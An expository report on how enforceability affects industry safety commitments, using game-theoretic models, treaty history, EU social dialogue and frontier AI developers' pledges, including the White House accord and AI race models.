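# Binding and non-binding industry safety commitments: who joins, what they concede and what they deliver

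## What it means for a voluntary commitment to bind

An industry safety commitment is a promise by one or more companies to limit the harm their work can do to employees, customers or the public. Some of these promises rest only on the company's reputation, while others let a court, a regulator, an arbitrator or an industry association penalise a company for breaking them. Drafters have to choose between the two, and a common view is that leaving out penalties attracts more companies but makes their signatures mean less. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing from a British research programme, makes the first of these points, that non-binding mechanisms attract participants more easily because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance.

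Two cases seem to fit. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its head of global affairs complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went beyond the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In September 2026 Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short pact on safety controls with no penalties or enforcement mechanism, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. In the other, older case, European employers' organisations have negotiated with trade unions at EU level for decades, and Aranea, Gooberman and Hauptmeier (2021), in *What Do European Employers' Organisations Do?*, found that they do so mostly to avoid binding rules.

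Neither case is that simple. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would sign a different EU code under the same Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signature as a continuation of the company's existing practice. Some unions are also content with non-binding texts. Prosser, Bechter and colleagues, in *Institutions or resources and capabilities?*, interviewed Swedish unions that showed little interest in binding ones. So the dislike of binding promises is real but uneven, and explaining it requires first defining "binding".

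Much of the confusion comes from the word "voluntary", which can mean that a company is free not to join or that it is free to break the promise after joining. A contract is voluntary only in the first sense. Nobody has to sign a lease, but a tenant who signs one can be sued for unpaid rent. The White House accord is voluntary in both senses. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can sue over it.

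An *enforceable commitment* is a promise whose breach lets someone other than the promiser impose a penalty, through a court, a regulator, an arbitrator or expulsion from an association. Breaching a *non-binding commitment* damages only the promiser's reputation or political goodwill. A company may be free to refuse either kind.

### The parts of bindingness

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the usual framework for analyzing how binding an agreement is. Its three categories were developed for agreements between states, but they fit companies with little adjustment. *Obligation* means that the parties are legally bound. *Precision* means that the wording defines unambiguously what they must do or avoid. *Delegation* means that third parties have authority to apply and interpret the rules and to settle disputes. An arrangement with high obligation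 and delegation is *hard law*, even if its wording is less precise. *Soft law* covers the many weaker combinations.

An invented clause shows how each part can move while the others stay put:

> The company will have an outside laboratory test every new product for fire risk, and will publish the results 30 days before the product goes on sale.

Suppose a company makes an exactly worded promise in a contract that sends disputes to an arbitrator. The promise ranks high on legal obligation, precision and outside judgment. If the contract also says "This document creates no legal obligations", the arbitrator can still announce whether the company kept its word, but the company owes nobody anything afterwards. If the obligation stays but the company promises only to "test new products appropriately", it remains bound, and the arbitrator decides what "appropriately" means. If the obligation and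 the exact wording stay but the company is the sole judge of whether it has complied, nobody else can declare a breach.

Some of these combinations are more common than others in real agreements. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues remark that a strong tribunal almost never exists without legal obligations for it to apply.

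Vague wording gives power to whoever made the promise if there is no judge to interpret it, but to judges if there is. American competition law has long prohibited "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that could mean nearly anything, and courts have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who would normally do 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down, while a sign that sets the limit at 55 will not.

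Drafters can also lower the obligation by adding qualifying words. The climate convention of the 1990s requires states to act only after considering their own development priorities, and the articles of the International Monetary Fund require members to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Adding "where commercially feasible" to the fire-risk clause would also lower the obligation, while leaving the 30 days and the arbitrator unchanged.

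The White House accord has become more precise, at least about timing, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no penalty for missing any of the new dates. The September text called for an external auditor but didn't say who would choose the auditor or what standards would apply. According to CNA, the signatories met officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed dates: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that January date.

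Enforceability as defined above is closest to delegation, but the third party must be able to impose a penalty as well as interpret the commitment. An auditor who reports only to the company's own board does not meet that test. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left coercion out of their definition because almost no international institution would meet one that required it. Companies are subject to national courts and regulators, so the stricter test is reasonable for them.

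### How a promise gains force

Six routes matter for industry commitments.

- Reputation gives a promise some force without any institution, since customers, staff, investors and governments may think worse of a company that breaks its word.
- An industry association can expel a member and withdraw whatever membership brought, such as a logo or access to buyers.
- Parties can write the promise into a contract and name an arbitrator, whose award a court will then enforce.
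- Regulators can tie a code to a statute, accepting adherence to the code as a way of showing compliance with duties that the statute imposes anyway.
- A law can hold a company to its own published statements, which exposes it to penalties for breaking a promise that it wrote itself.
- Public authorities can turn an agreement between private parties into law, binding firms that never signed it.

A commitment backed only by reputation is non-binding in the sense used here. A code tied to a statute is harder to classify. The EU's code on AI-generated content is voluntary, but the labelling duties behind it are law either way, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, and a company that ignores those duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that refuses the code must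 still meet those duties, but it gives up a documented way of proving that it has. Such a code mostly adds precision to the statute, along with a *members-only benefit*, an advantage that only signatories get.

When a negotiated agreement becomes law, the firms it covers can't stay out, even though the negotiators were free to refuse it. Counting those firms as "participants" would make any statute look like a voluntary scheme with very high participation.

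### Why a count of signatories says little

*Participation* means how many of the eligible parties join, and which ones. (In research on European social dialogue, the word often means attending meetings, as it does for Prosser and colleagues, but an organisation can attend for years without signing anything.) Participation is the easiest thing to measure, and officials like to announce it, but it needs to be considered alongside three other measures.

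*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the *depth* of an agreement as the extent to which it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the paper suggests using either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend as a rough substitute. If a firm that has increased its safety spending by 10% every year pledges another 10%, it has promised a good deal relative to its spending at signing but nothing relative to the trend.

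A *concession* is something a party gives up in negotiation. It can be a burden that a company accepts, or a clause that the other side weakens to win the company's signature. A rising number of signatories can therefore be bad news, because participation may have grown at the expense of depth. For example, the drafters might cut the 30 days in the fire-risk clause to five to get three more firms to sign.

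*Compliance* is the match between what members promised and what they do. Downs and colleagues trust this measure least, because a high rate of compliance may show only that states promised little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces, Haydn instead of Mahler. Downs and colleagues argue that states choose their treaties in the same way.

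A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Ten firms make a dangerous product. Nine test it for four weeks before sale, and one tests it for three. All ten sign a commitment to test for four weeks, and all ten comply. Four of the nine sign a rival commitment to test for eight weeks, and three of those four comply.

| | Four-week text | Eight-week text |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that sign | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
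| Signatories that comply | 100% | 75% |
| Extra weeks of testing, all firms together | 1 | 12 |

The eight-week text has fewer signatures and lower compliance, but it produces twelve times as much additional testing. That does not quite settle which text is better, because if the firm that tested for three weeks was the one whose products caught fire, the single extra week may have mattered more than the other twelve. A measure of participation therefore has to include which parties join, as well as how many.

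People also disagree about the depth of the White House accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large developers, probably goes too far in claiming that every signatory already operated all four layers of control in the text, which would put the accord's depth at zero. In December the companies were still agreeing to hire an external auditor, which would be odd if each already had one that met the terms. The accord also covers models that break into outside systems, and three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. So even a promise to make existing controls work could be deep, if anyone were able to hold the companies to it.

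### Comparing members with outsiders

Comparing the firms in a safety programme with those outside it is a misleading test of the programme whenever firms chose for themselves whether to join.

Suppose that careful firms join a programme because they have to change little to do so. Each member has two accidents a year and each outsider six, the same as before the programme began. A researcher who looks only at the later years will credit the programme with preventing four accidents per firm each year, when it prevented none. The same comparison can also understate a programme's effect. Under *adverse selection*, a programme attracts mainly the worst performers, because joining improves their image without requiring anything of them. If members had eight accidents a year before joining and five afterwards, while outsiders had four throughout, the programme has done a lot of good, but its members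 still look worse than outsiders.

Following the same firms over time helps show whether a programme works, but a firm may join just after new managers have decided to spend more on safety, and the results of their decision then look like effects of the programme. Evidence is more convincing when firms don't choose whether they are covered, or when the same rule takes effect for similar firms at different dates.

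Enforceability makes the problem worse because the prospect of a penalty may change who joins and what they agree to. A simple comparison of programmes with and without penalties would then also reflect differences in their members and commitments.

### The two main cases

*Sectoral social dialogue* is the standing negotiation between European employers' organisations and trade unions, called the *social partners*, in a single industry. They meet in committees that the European Commission established from 1998 onwards. The EU Textiles Ecosystem Platform's *Cross-industry and sectoral social dialogue* (2025) counts 44 of these committees, in industries that include textiles, agriculture and construction. A committee can issue a joint opinion or guidelines with no legal force. It can also conclude an *autonomous agreement*, which the social partners' national members must carry out even though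 EU law does not enforce it, or the two sides can ask the EU to turn their agreement into law. The social partners therefore choose how binding to make their commitments on each topic. Because each side wants something in return, concessions are easier to trace than in a pledge that companies draft among themselves. However, the signatories are organisations, and the cost of complying falls largely on employers who did not take part in the negotiations.

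The other case is the safety commitments of *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, from 2023 to late 2026. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces a typical early set, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company undertook to publish a *safety framework*, a policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Each was to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Within about two years, many of the same companies also faced European codes tied to a statute and American laws about their own published policies, so we can compare how the same firms responded to different kinds of pressure. But the group is small, and its technology, its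 competitors and the politics around it were all changing at the same time, so some of the evidence has to come from treaties, laboratory experiments and older industry programmes.

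## How enforceability changes the decision to join

A company considering an enforceable commitment has to guess what its rivals will do. If it can benefit from their compliance without complying itself, a penalty for breach is a reason to stay out. But if it is willing to comply and mainly fears that its rivals will cheat, the same penalty is a reason to sign. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have developed both arguments, mostly for treaties.

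### Why a penalty can keep firms away

In a hypothetical industry of ten identical firms, complying with a safety rule costs a firm 3.5 and brings every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1, because one firm's accident damages the reputation of them all. Complying therefore leaves a firm 2.5 worse off, whatever the other nine do. Yet if all ten comply, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, a situation in which each party does best by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

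If the commitment is non-binding, all ten firms sign, because a signature costs nothing, and none complies. The total gain is 0.

Now suppose that signing binds, so that every signatory complies, and that the signatories go ahead only if doing so leaves them better off.

1. With *k* signatories, each of them gets *k* − 3.5, and each firm outside gets *k* without paying anything.
2. Three signatories would each get −0.5, so they would abandon the plan. Four would each get 0.5, so they go ahead.
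3. If one of the four withdrew, the other three would abandon the plan and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. It stays.
4. A fifth firm already gets 4 by staying outside. If it joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. It stays out, and so do the other five.

| | Signatories | Firms that comply | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
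| Binding | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| Binding, all ten join | 10 | 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Enforceability reduces the number of signatories from ten to four, as is commonly expected, but it raises what they achieve from zero to 26.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similar result for treaties. No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it lasts only if its members do better by keeping to it than by abandoning it. In both of Barrett's models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The same is true of the ten-firm example when the number of firms grows. If the industry had a hundred firms, four would still sign. The total gain would be 386, or 4% of what full compliance would bring, compared with 40% in the industry of ten.

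One remedy is a members-only benefit. Joining leaves a firm 2.5 worse off on balance, so a benefit worth at least 2.5 can bring in all ten firms, for a total of 65 before counting the benefit. (At exactly 2.5 a firm is indifferent, and above that it prefers to join.) A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If it is worth 1, membership falls from four to three, because three signatories already come out ahead, at 3 − 3.5 + 1 = 0.5 each, and a fourth has no reason to join them.

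A treaty can encourage countries to join by denying benefits to non-members or penalizing them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, cite a suggestion from Barrett's 2003 book that members share the results of joint research and keep them from outsiders. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, members instead threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits that threat with bringing countries in. He points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out. Countries believed this one, he adds, because restricting trade was in members' own interest in this case, as they worried that production would move to non-members. He thought trade sanctions impractical for greenhouse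 gases because almost every traded good involves them, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) he warned that strong sanctions might lack both credibility and legitimacy.

The Protocol may also be a weaker example than it looks. Downs and colleagues note that most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it. If so, the threat brought countries into an agreement that required fairly little of them.

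### How large a penalty has to be

The ten-firm example assumed that signatories comply. According to Downs and colleagues, for that to happen an offender must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the offence. The punishment need not match the harm done to others. In the example, a firm that breaches saves 3.5 but loses its own benefit of 1, so a fine of 2.5 is enough if every breach is detected.

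If inspectors catch a breach with probability *q*, a fine *F* deters it when *q* × *F* is at least 2.5, so the smallest sufficient fine is 2.5 ÷ *q*. That fine is 5 if inspectors catch half of all breaches and 25 if they catch one in ten.

Better detection can therefore replace a larger fine, and the history of oil pollution at sea suggests how much detection can matter. For more than two decades, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Authorities could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Compliance became almost perfect. Both the chance of detection and the penalty went up, so this case can't show which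 contributed more to compliance.

Deeper commitments need heavier penalties because there is more to gain from cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that both have 100% tariffs and punish violations by suspending their agreement for a time. To sustain a 5% tariff cut, they need to threaten a suspension of only two periods, but even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

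Honest firms can also be put off joining if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose that inspectors catch half of all breaches but also wrongly fine one complying firm in ten. Breaching then raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to be at least 6.25 to deter breaches. A firm that always complies expects to lose 0.625 to wrongful fines, which is more than the 0.5 that each of the four signatories would otherwise gain. The agreement would need a fifth signatory to be worth joining.

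Some parties also want low penalties because they are unsure of their own future conduct. In trade, according to Downs and colleagues, political leaders prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant violations but low enough to let them give in when an industry demands protection badly enough. A company that can't predict what its competitors will launch next year has a similar reason to avoid a large fine.

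A penalty does little to deter members who can leave before it is imposed. Barrett therefore treats participation as a harder problem than compliance. A member can gain at most as much by cheating as it would by acting as an outsider, so a threat strong enough to stop it leaving is also strong enough to make it comply. The terms of exit therefore matter for companies, which can escape an industry association's fine by resigning but remain bound by a statute.

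### Why a penalty can bring firms in

In the ten-firm example, breaching pays even when every rival complies. That is not true of every industry. Suppose instead that customers reward an industry in which everyone is careful, and that two firms face these payoffs:

| | Rival complies | Rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | −2 |
| Firm breaches | 2 | 0 |

Each firm prefers to comply if its rival does, because it gets 3 rather than 2, but it loses 2 if it complies alone. If a firm thinks its rival will comply with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2 from complying and 2*q* from breaching. Complying is at least as good as breaching only when *q* is at least 2/3. Two firms that both want to comply may therefore both breach, for example if each is only 60% sure that the other will comply. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*.

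Enforcement gives a firm the missing assurance that its rival will comply. An expected penalty of 0.5 for breach lowers the confidence a firm needs in its rival's compliance from 2/3 to 1/2, and an expected penalty of 2 makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does. In the prisoners' dilemma above, however, any expected penalty below 2.5 changes nothing. A firm in an assurance game should want the penalty to apply to itself as well, because that persuades its rival to comply.

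Informal trust may be enough between two firms but far too little among ten, because it is harder for a firm to be sure that all its rivals will comply when it has more of them. Suppose a firm has nine rivals instead of one, and a single cheat among the nine would do as much damage as the lone rival's cheating. If the nine decide independently, the firm has to be about 96% sure of each one to be 2/3 sure that they will all comply.

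Scholars disagree about how common such games are. Barrett accepts that many international problems resemble them, but objects to the conclusion that free-riding is therefore unimportant, because pollution and overfishing are mostly prisoners' dilemmas. He adds that one agreement can contain both kinds of game. Under a treaty with trade sanctions against outsiders, each country wants to join if enough others do, but would still prefer that the others make the cuts in pollution.

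Bernauer and colleagues expect a treaty's monitoring and enforcement provisions to deter countries from joining, because both limit a government's freedom of action. But they expect procedures for settling disputes to attract countries, because a neutral body can tell a real violation from a mistaken accusation, which matters to countries that intend to comply but fear wrongful penalties.

### What a signature reveals

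An enforceable promise can also help customers and regulators tell careful firms from careless ones. Suppose a careful firm can meet a safety standard at a cost of 1 and a careless firm at a cost of 4, and buyers will pay 3 extra to a firm they believe to be careful. If the promise is non-binding, both kinds of firm sign and buyers learn nothing. If breaking the promise carries an expected penalty of more than 3, a careless firm loses by signing whether it complies or not, while a careful firm gains 2. Only careful firms sign, so buyers can rely on the signature. This *signalling* works because the promise costs a careless firm more than a careful one.

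In this example, the penalty reduces participation but gives careful firms more reason to join. Before the penalty, any firm could sign, so buyers had no reason to pay signatories extra.

Without a penalty for non-compliance, a programme can attract mostly poor performers, a problem known as adverse selection. Once buyers notice, careful firms have a reason to leave. The chemical industry's own safety programme is a well-known suspected case.

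The weakness of signalling as a safety measure is that careless firms stay outside the agreement, and they may be the ones that cause accidents. Downs and colleagues discuss limiting an agreement to states that will seldom need to break it, so that those states can accept deeper commitments. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether negotiators have to choose between deep commitments and wide membership.

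### Minimum-membership clauses

A *minimum-membership clause* keeps a commitment from taking effect until a certain number of parties, or certain named ones, have signed. In the assurance game, a clause that requires both signatures removes the risk of complying alone, because a firm that signs is bound only if its rival is bound too.

Such a clause can also solve the prisoners' dilemma, but only if firms expect the signatories to keep to it. If the ten-firm agreement needs all ten signatures, a firm that refuses gets 0 and a firm that signs gets 6.5, so all ten sign. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine could drop the clause and still get 5.5 each, and the tenth would then get 9. If the tenth expects them to do that, it will hold out. A minimum of four doesn't have this problem, because three signatories would lose by going ahead.

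Barrett points out that parties can renegotiate, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did several times in about ten years. In standard theory, patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any degree of cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating. That result no longer holds for three or more players in a prisoners' dilemma if they can renegotiate, because the threats may stop being believable. Requiring a high minimum number of signatories also creates a risk that too few parties sign and the agreement does not take effect.

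### A race between two AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to competition in AI. In its model, two developers race for a large prize, and each can work safely or unsafely. Working safely reduces a developer's payoff in each round, and an unsafe developer avoids that loss and moves at speed *s*, which is higher than the safe speed of 1. But if an unsafe developer wins, a disaster occurs with probability *p* and wipes out everything it has gained.

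In most of the published results the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and *s* is 1.5. The ordinary income and costs of each round are so small by comparison that they can be left out. The prize, averaged over the rounds it takes to win, then comes to the following:

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each.
- Two unsafe developers finish sooner and get 75 × (1 − *p*) each.
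- An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 150 × (1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33. Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe conduct prevails if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. They call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off safe but most end up unsafe.

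The dilemma zone contains both situations described earlier, although Han and colleagues do not separate them. Within the zone, the race is a prisoners' dilemma when *p* is below 2/3. At *p* = 0.5, for example, a developer facing a safe rival gets 75 from being unsafe and 50 from being safe. When *p* is above 2/3, a developer does better by matching a safe rival. At *p* = 0.7, it gets 45 from being unsafe and 50 from being safe, but it would choose to be safe only if it were at least about 82% sure that its rival would be too.

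Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe before the race starts. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty, while one that signs and then works unsafely can be slowed down. In one version the rival imposes the penalty and loses some of its own speed, and in the other an outside institution imposes it.

In the model, developers can sign and comply, sign and cheat, or refuse to sign and act either safely or unsafely. In the version where rivals can punish, developers can also sign, comply and punish cheats. When the risk of disaster is low, developers that refuse to sign and take risks take over the population. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, those that sign, comply and punish take over. At higher risks, those that act safely without signing take over. If punishing greatly harms the punisher, some cheats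 survive.

Han and colleagues compare the optional pledge with a rule that punishes all unsafe work, whether or not the developer has signed. When punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, that rule makes developers work safely even where the risk is low and both would gain from speed, which they call over-regulation. When the burden is heavy, the rule leaves a lot of unsafe work in the dilemma zone. The optional pledge does better on both counts. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing. Halving the penalty reduces over-regulation but makes the dilemma zone less safe.

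Part of the reason is that a developer who refuses to sign can't free-ride on its rival's safety. Developers who are willing to sign work unsafely if their rival refuses, so at *p* = 0.5 a refuser who takes risks gets 37.5, while two honest signatories get 50 each. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, an outsider did eight times as well as a member. The lack of free-riding can't be the whole explanation, though, because Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a variant where willing signatories stay safe even without a pledge.

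The model has some serious limits. Disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so what counts as over-regulation may be the caution that the public would want. Every breach is detected, and there are only two players. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players, but leave pledges among several developers to future work. Barrett sees a huge difference between prisoners' dilemmas with two players and with three, and the ten-firm example supports him. A pledge that needs every developer's signature is easy to defend when there are two, but with ten, nine may be tempted to go ahead without the tenth.

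### More developers and hidden breaches

Newer models relax some of these assumptions, though usually one at a time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers who would all lose their stakes in a catastrophe. In an illustrative example with three developers, racing gets them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A limit on research that applies to all three lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and most of the race continues. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every developer. He also finds that the White House accord would not slow the race in his model, because it sets no limit on speed.

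The percentages come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The dependence on full membership is the more useful result, but it concerns what a limit does once it applies, not why a developer would accept one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats joining and complying as separate decisions, but it covers governments instead of companies and leaves out renegotiation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a different AI race game to more than two companies, which choose only between safe and unsafe development in each round.

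*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can hide their progress. Each chooses how fast to advance, and getting ahead of safety research, which moves at its own pace, exposes both to disaster. A race is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, while the firms hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A binding pledge could help most in this range by assuring each firm that the other will hold back, although the model does not include one. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

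Other models compare spending money on penalties with spending it on rewards. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, uses a two-player prisoners' dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and the players split the cost of setting up a commitment. Each player gains 1 from cooperation, so together they will accept a setup cost of up to 2. A reward of 2 for each signatory that complies raises that limit to 6, but a larger fine doesn't raise it, because players who refuse to sign never pay the fine.

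Paying firms just to sign is riskier. In Han's model it helps up to a point, but if it takes too much of the budget, little is left for enforcing the promise and cheats take over. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) also found rewards more effective than penalties, in a model of two firms that do best by adopting different technologies. In one of its two settings, however, shifting the reward money from compliance to signing steadily reduced coordination, almost to zero. These models assume that a fine costs the institution as much as a reward of the same size. That favours rewards, because an effective fine rarely has to be imposed, while every firm that complies collects its reward.

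### When each argument should hold

A penalty should deter firms from joining when breaching is profitable even if every rival complies, and when outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation as much as members do. The effect should be strongest in a large industry whose commitment gives members no exclusive benefit. It should be weak for a shallow commitment, since few firms expect to break a promise that requires little of them. Bernauer and colleagues cite a further condition from a 2004 model by Gilligan, in which a deeper commitment reduces membership only if all members have to accept the same level. If each firm can set its own level, those more cautious about safety can promise more without driving the others away.

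A penalty should attract firms that would comply if they could trust their rivals to do the same. This is most likely when there are few competitors, breaches are discovered quickly, and the commitment takes effect only once the main rivals have signed. Firms should also welcome a penalty if customers or regulators reward members they can trust. Secrecy weakens both reasons to join, because even a large fine gives no assurance if nobody can check whether members comply.

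These conditions also suggest a way to interpret a firm's refusal to sign. A firm that lacks assurance should become more willing to sign as more of its rivals sign. A free-rider should stay out, since it gains from their restraint without signing. This test works only if the text of the commitment stays the same, as it does in all of these models. In real negotiations, a firm that dislikes a penalty can also bargain for a weaker promise.

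## How enforceability changes what the parties concede

A company that dislikes a penalty can hold out until its rivals give way on the clause it minds most, or get that clause weakened and then sign, rather than reject the whole agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains holding out. He argues that governments have to choose one of many possible deals before anyone can enforce it, so they bargain with enforcement in mind.

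### Holding out for a better clause

Suppose two firms agree on everything in a safety agreement except one clause. Getting its own version of the clause is worth 2 a year to each firm, and each loses 1 for every month without an agreement. If the agreement will bind for ten years from signature, the clause is worth 20 in total, so a firm can hold out for up to 20 months before its losses exceed the gain. If the firms can revise the agreement after one year, the clause is worth 2, and the limit is two months. These limits assume that the firm is sure to win. With an even chance of winning, they are half as long.

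Weak enforcement has the same effect as a short term. If the ten-year agreement is non-binding and the firm expects its rival to drop the clause after two years, the firm would accept at most four months of delay in exchange for it. If the firm expects its rival to ignore the clause from the start, it has no reason to wait.

In Fearon's model, two governments would each accept either of two deals but disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, which game theorists call a *war of attrition*. Once one does, they enter a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which either can cheat for a while before the other notices. In Fearon's example, each government's preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other deal, and leaders discount future benefits by 10% a year. In the slowest case, the average delay is one year, and the governments settle within a year about 63% of the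 time. If they discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the average delay would double and they would settle within a year 39% of the time.

A government that cares about the future has more to lose from being caught cheating, which makes a deal easier to enforce. It also has more to gain from waiting for better terms, which makes a deal harder to reach. When neither possible deal is enforceable, Fearon expects governments to skip serious bargaining and perhaps sign something vague for political reasons. A quick and friendly negotiation may therefore be a sign that nobody expects the result to bind.

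Fearon's examples come from arms control and trade. In the 1950s the United States could not reliably check whether the Soviet Union was disarming, and its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles, the two sides argued at length about which ones to count. In the trade talks of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire.

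A comparison in Victor's *Enforcing International Law* (2000) fits the theory. Environmental treaties, which rarely have strong enforcement, typically take about two years to negotiate, while the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) took eight. But the WTO package contained 22 agreements, so its complexity may explain much of the extra time. Victor also suggests that environmental negotiators hurry because the public wants visible progress.

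The model's biggest simplification is allowing only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that in standard models, parties typically settle at once if they can agree on terms between the two and know how much the other side needs an agreement. If they don't know this, delay can return, because a party can wait to show that it doesn't urgently need an agreement.

Holding out is also riskier when there are more than two parties, because the others may go ahead without the one that is stalling. If each month of delay brought a 10% chance of exclusion, and exclusion would cost the firm in the example 30, the firm would lose money by waiting four months, even if it were otherwise certain to win its clause. Without that risk, it could wait up to 20 months. When European governments negotiated their single market in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own whenever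 talks with Britain stalled. An employers' organisation facing a single trade union can't threaten to replace it, and their talks can end without an agreement, as the European negotiations on a binding telework agreement did in 2023.

### Weakening a clause that stays binding

Weakening the clause is often easier than waiting. Consider an invented agreement among chemical companies:

> Each member will fit an automatic shut-off valve to every storage tank by 1 January 2030, and will pay €50,000 for each tank that lacks one after that date.

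One member has 100 tanks, 40 of which already have valves, so it would have to fit valves to the other 60. Its negotiator could reduce that burden in at least five ways without changing the fine.

| Change | New wording | Valves the member must still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | "adequate shut-off protection" instead of a valve | Depends on who decides what is adequate |
| Exemption | "except tanks under 500 cubic metres" | 15, if 45 of the 60 tanks are small |
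| Escape clause | "may postpone the work in a year of exceptional financial difficulty" | 60, but possibly years late |
| Lower target | "at least half of its tanks" | 10 |
| Opt-out by chapter | "may decline the chapter on storage" | None, if it declines |

All these versions are formally binding, and a member that declines the chapter still counts as a signatory. Comparing successive drafts, such as those of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, can reveal concessions that are not visible in the final list of signatories.

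Some of the five changes do more harm than others. A lower target applies to everyone, including firms that would have accepted the original, while an opt-out leaves the full duty in place for members that want it. An escape clause may even lead members to commit to more. A company worried about a bad year might accept 60 valves with the right to postpone but only 30 without it. Charging a fee for each postponement would discourage members from claiming exceptional difficulty every year. Bernauer and colleagues cite several studies in which more countries ratified treaties with escape clauses or other flexible provisions.

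Lower targets are common in environmental treaties. In 1985 European governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 level within eight years. Victor notes that several had met the target almost as soon as they signed, because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up city air.

Negotiators can also weaken the penalty itself. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on most of their commitments before they designed a procedure for handling violations. By then, according to Victor, countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a mild procedure. Some members blocked attempts to add sanctions because they worried about facing them. The threats of trade sanctions that influenced violators came from outside the procedure.

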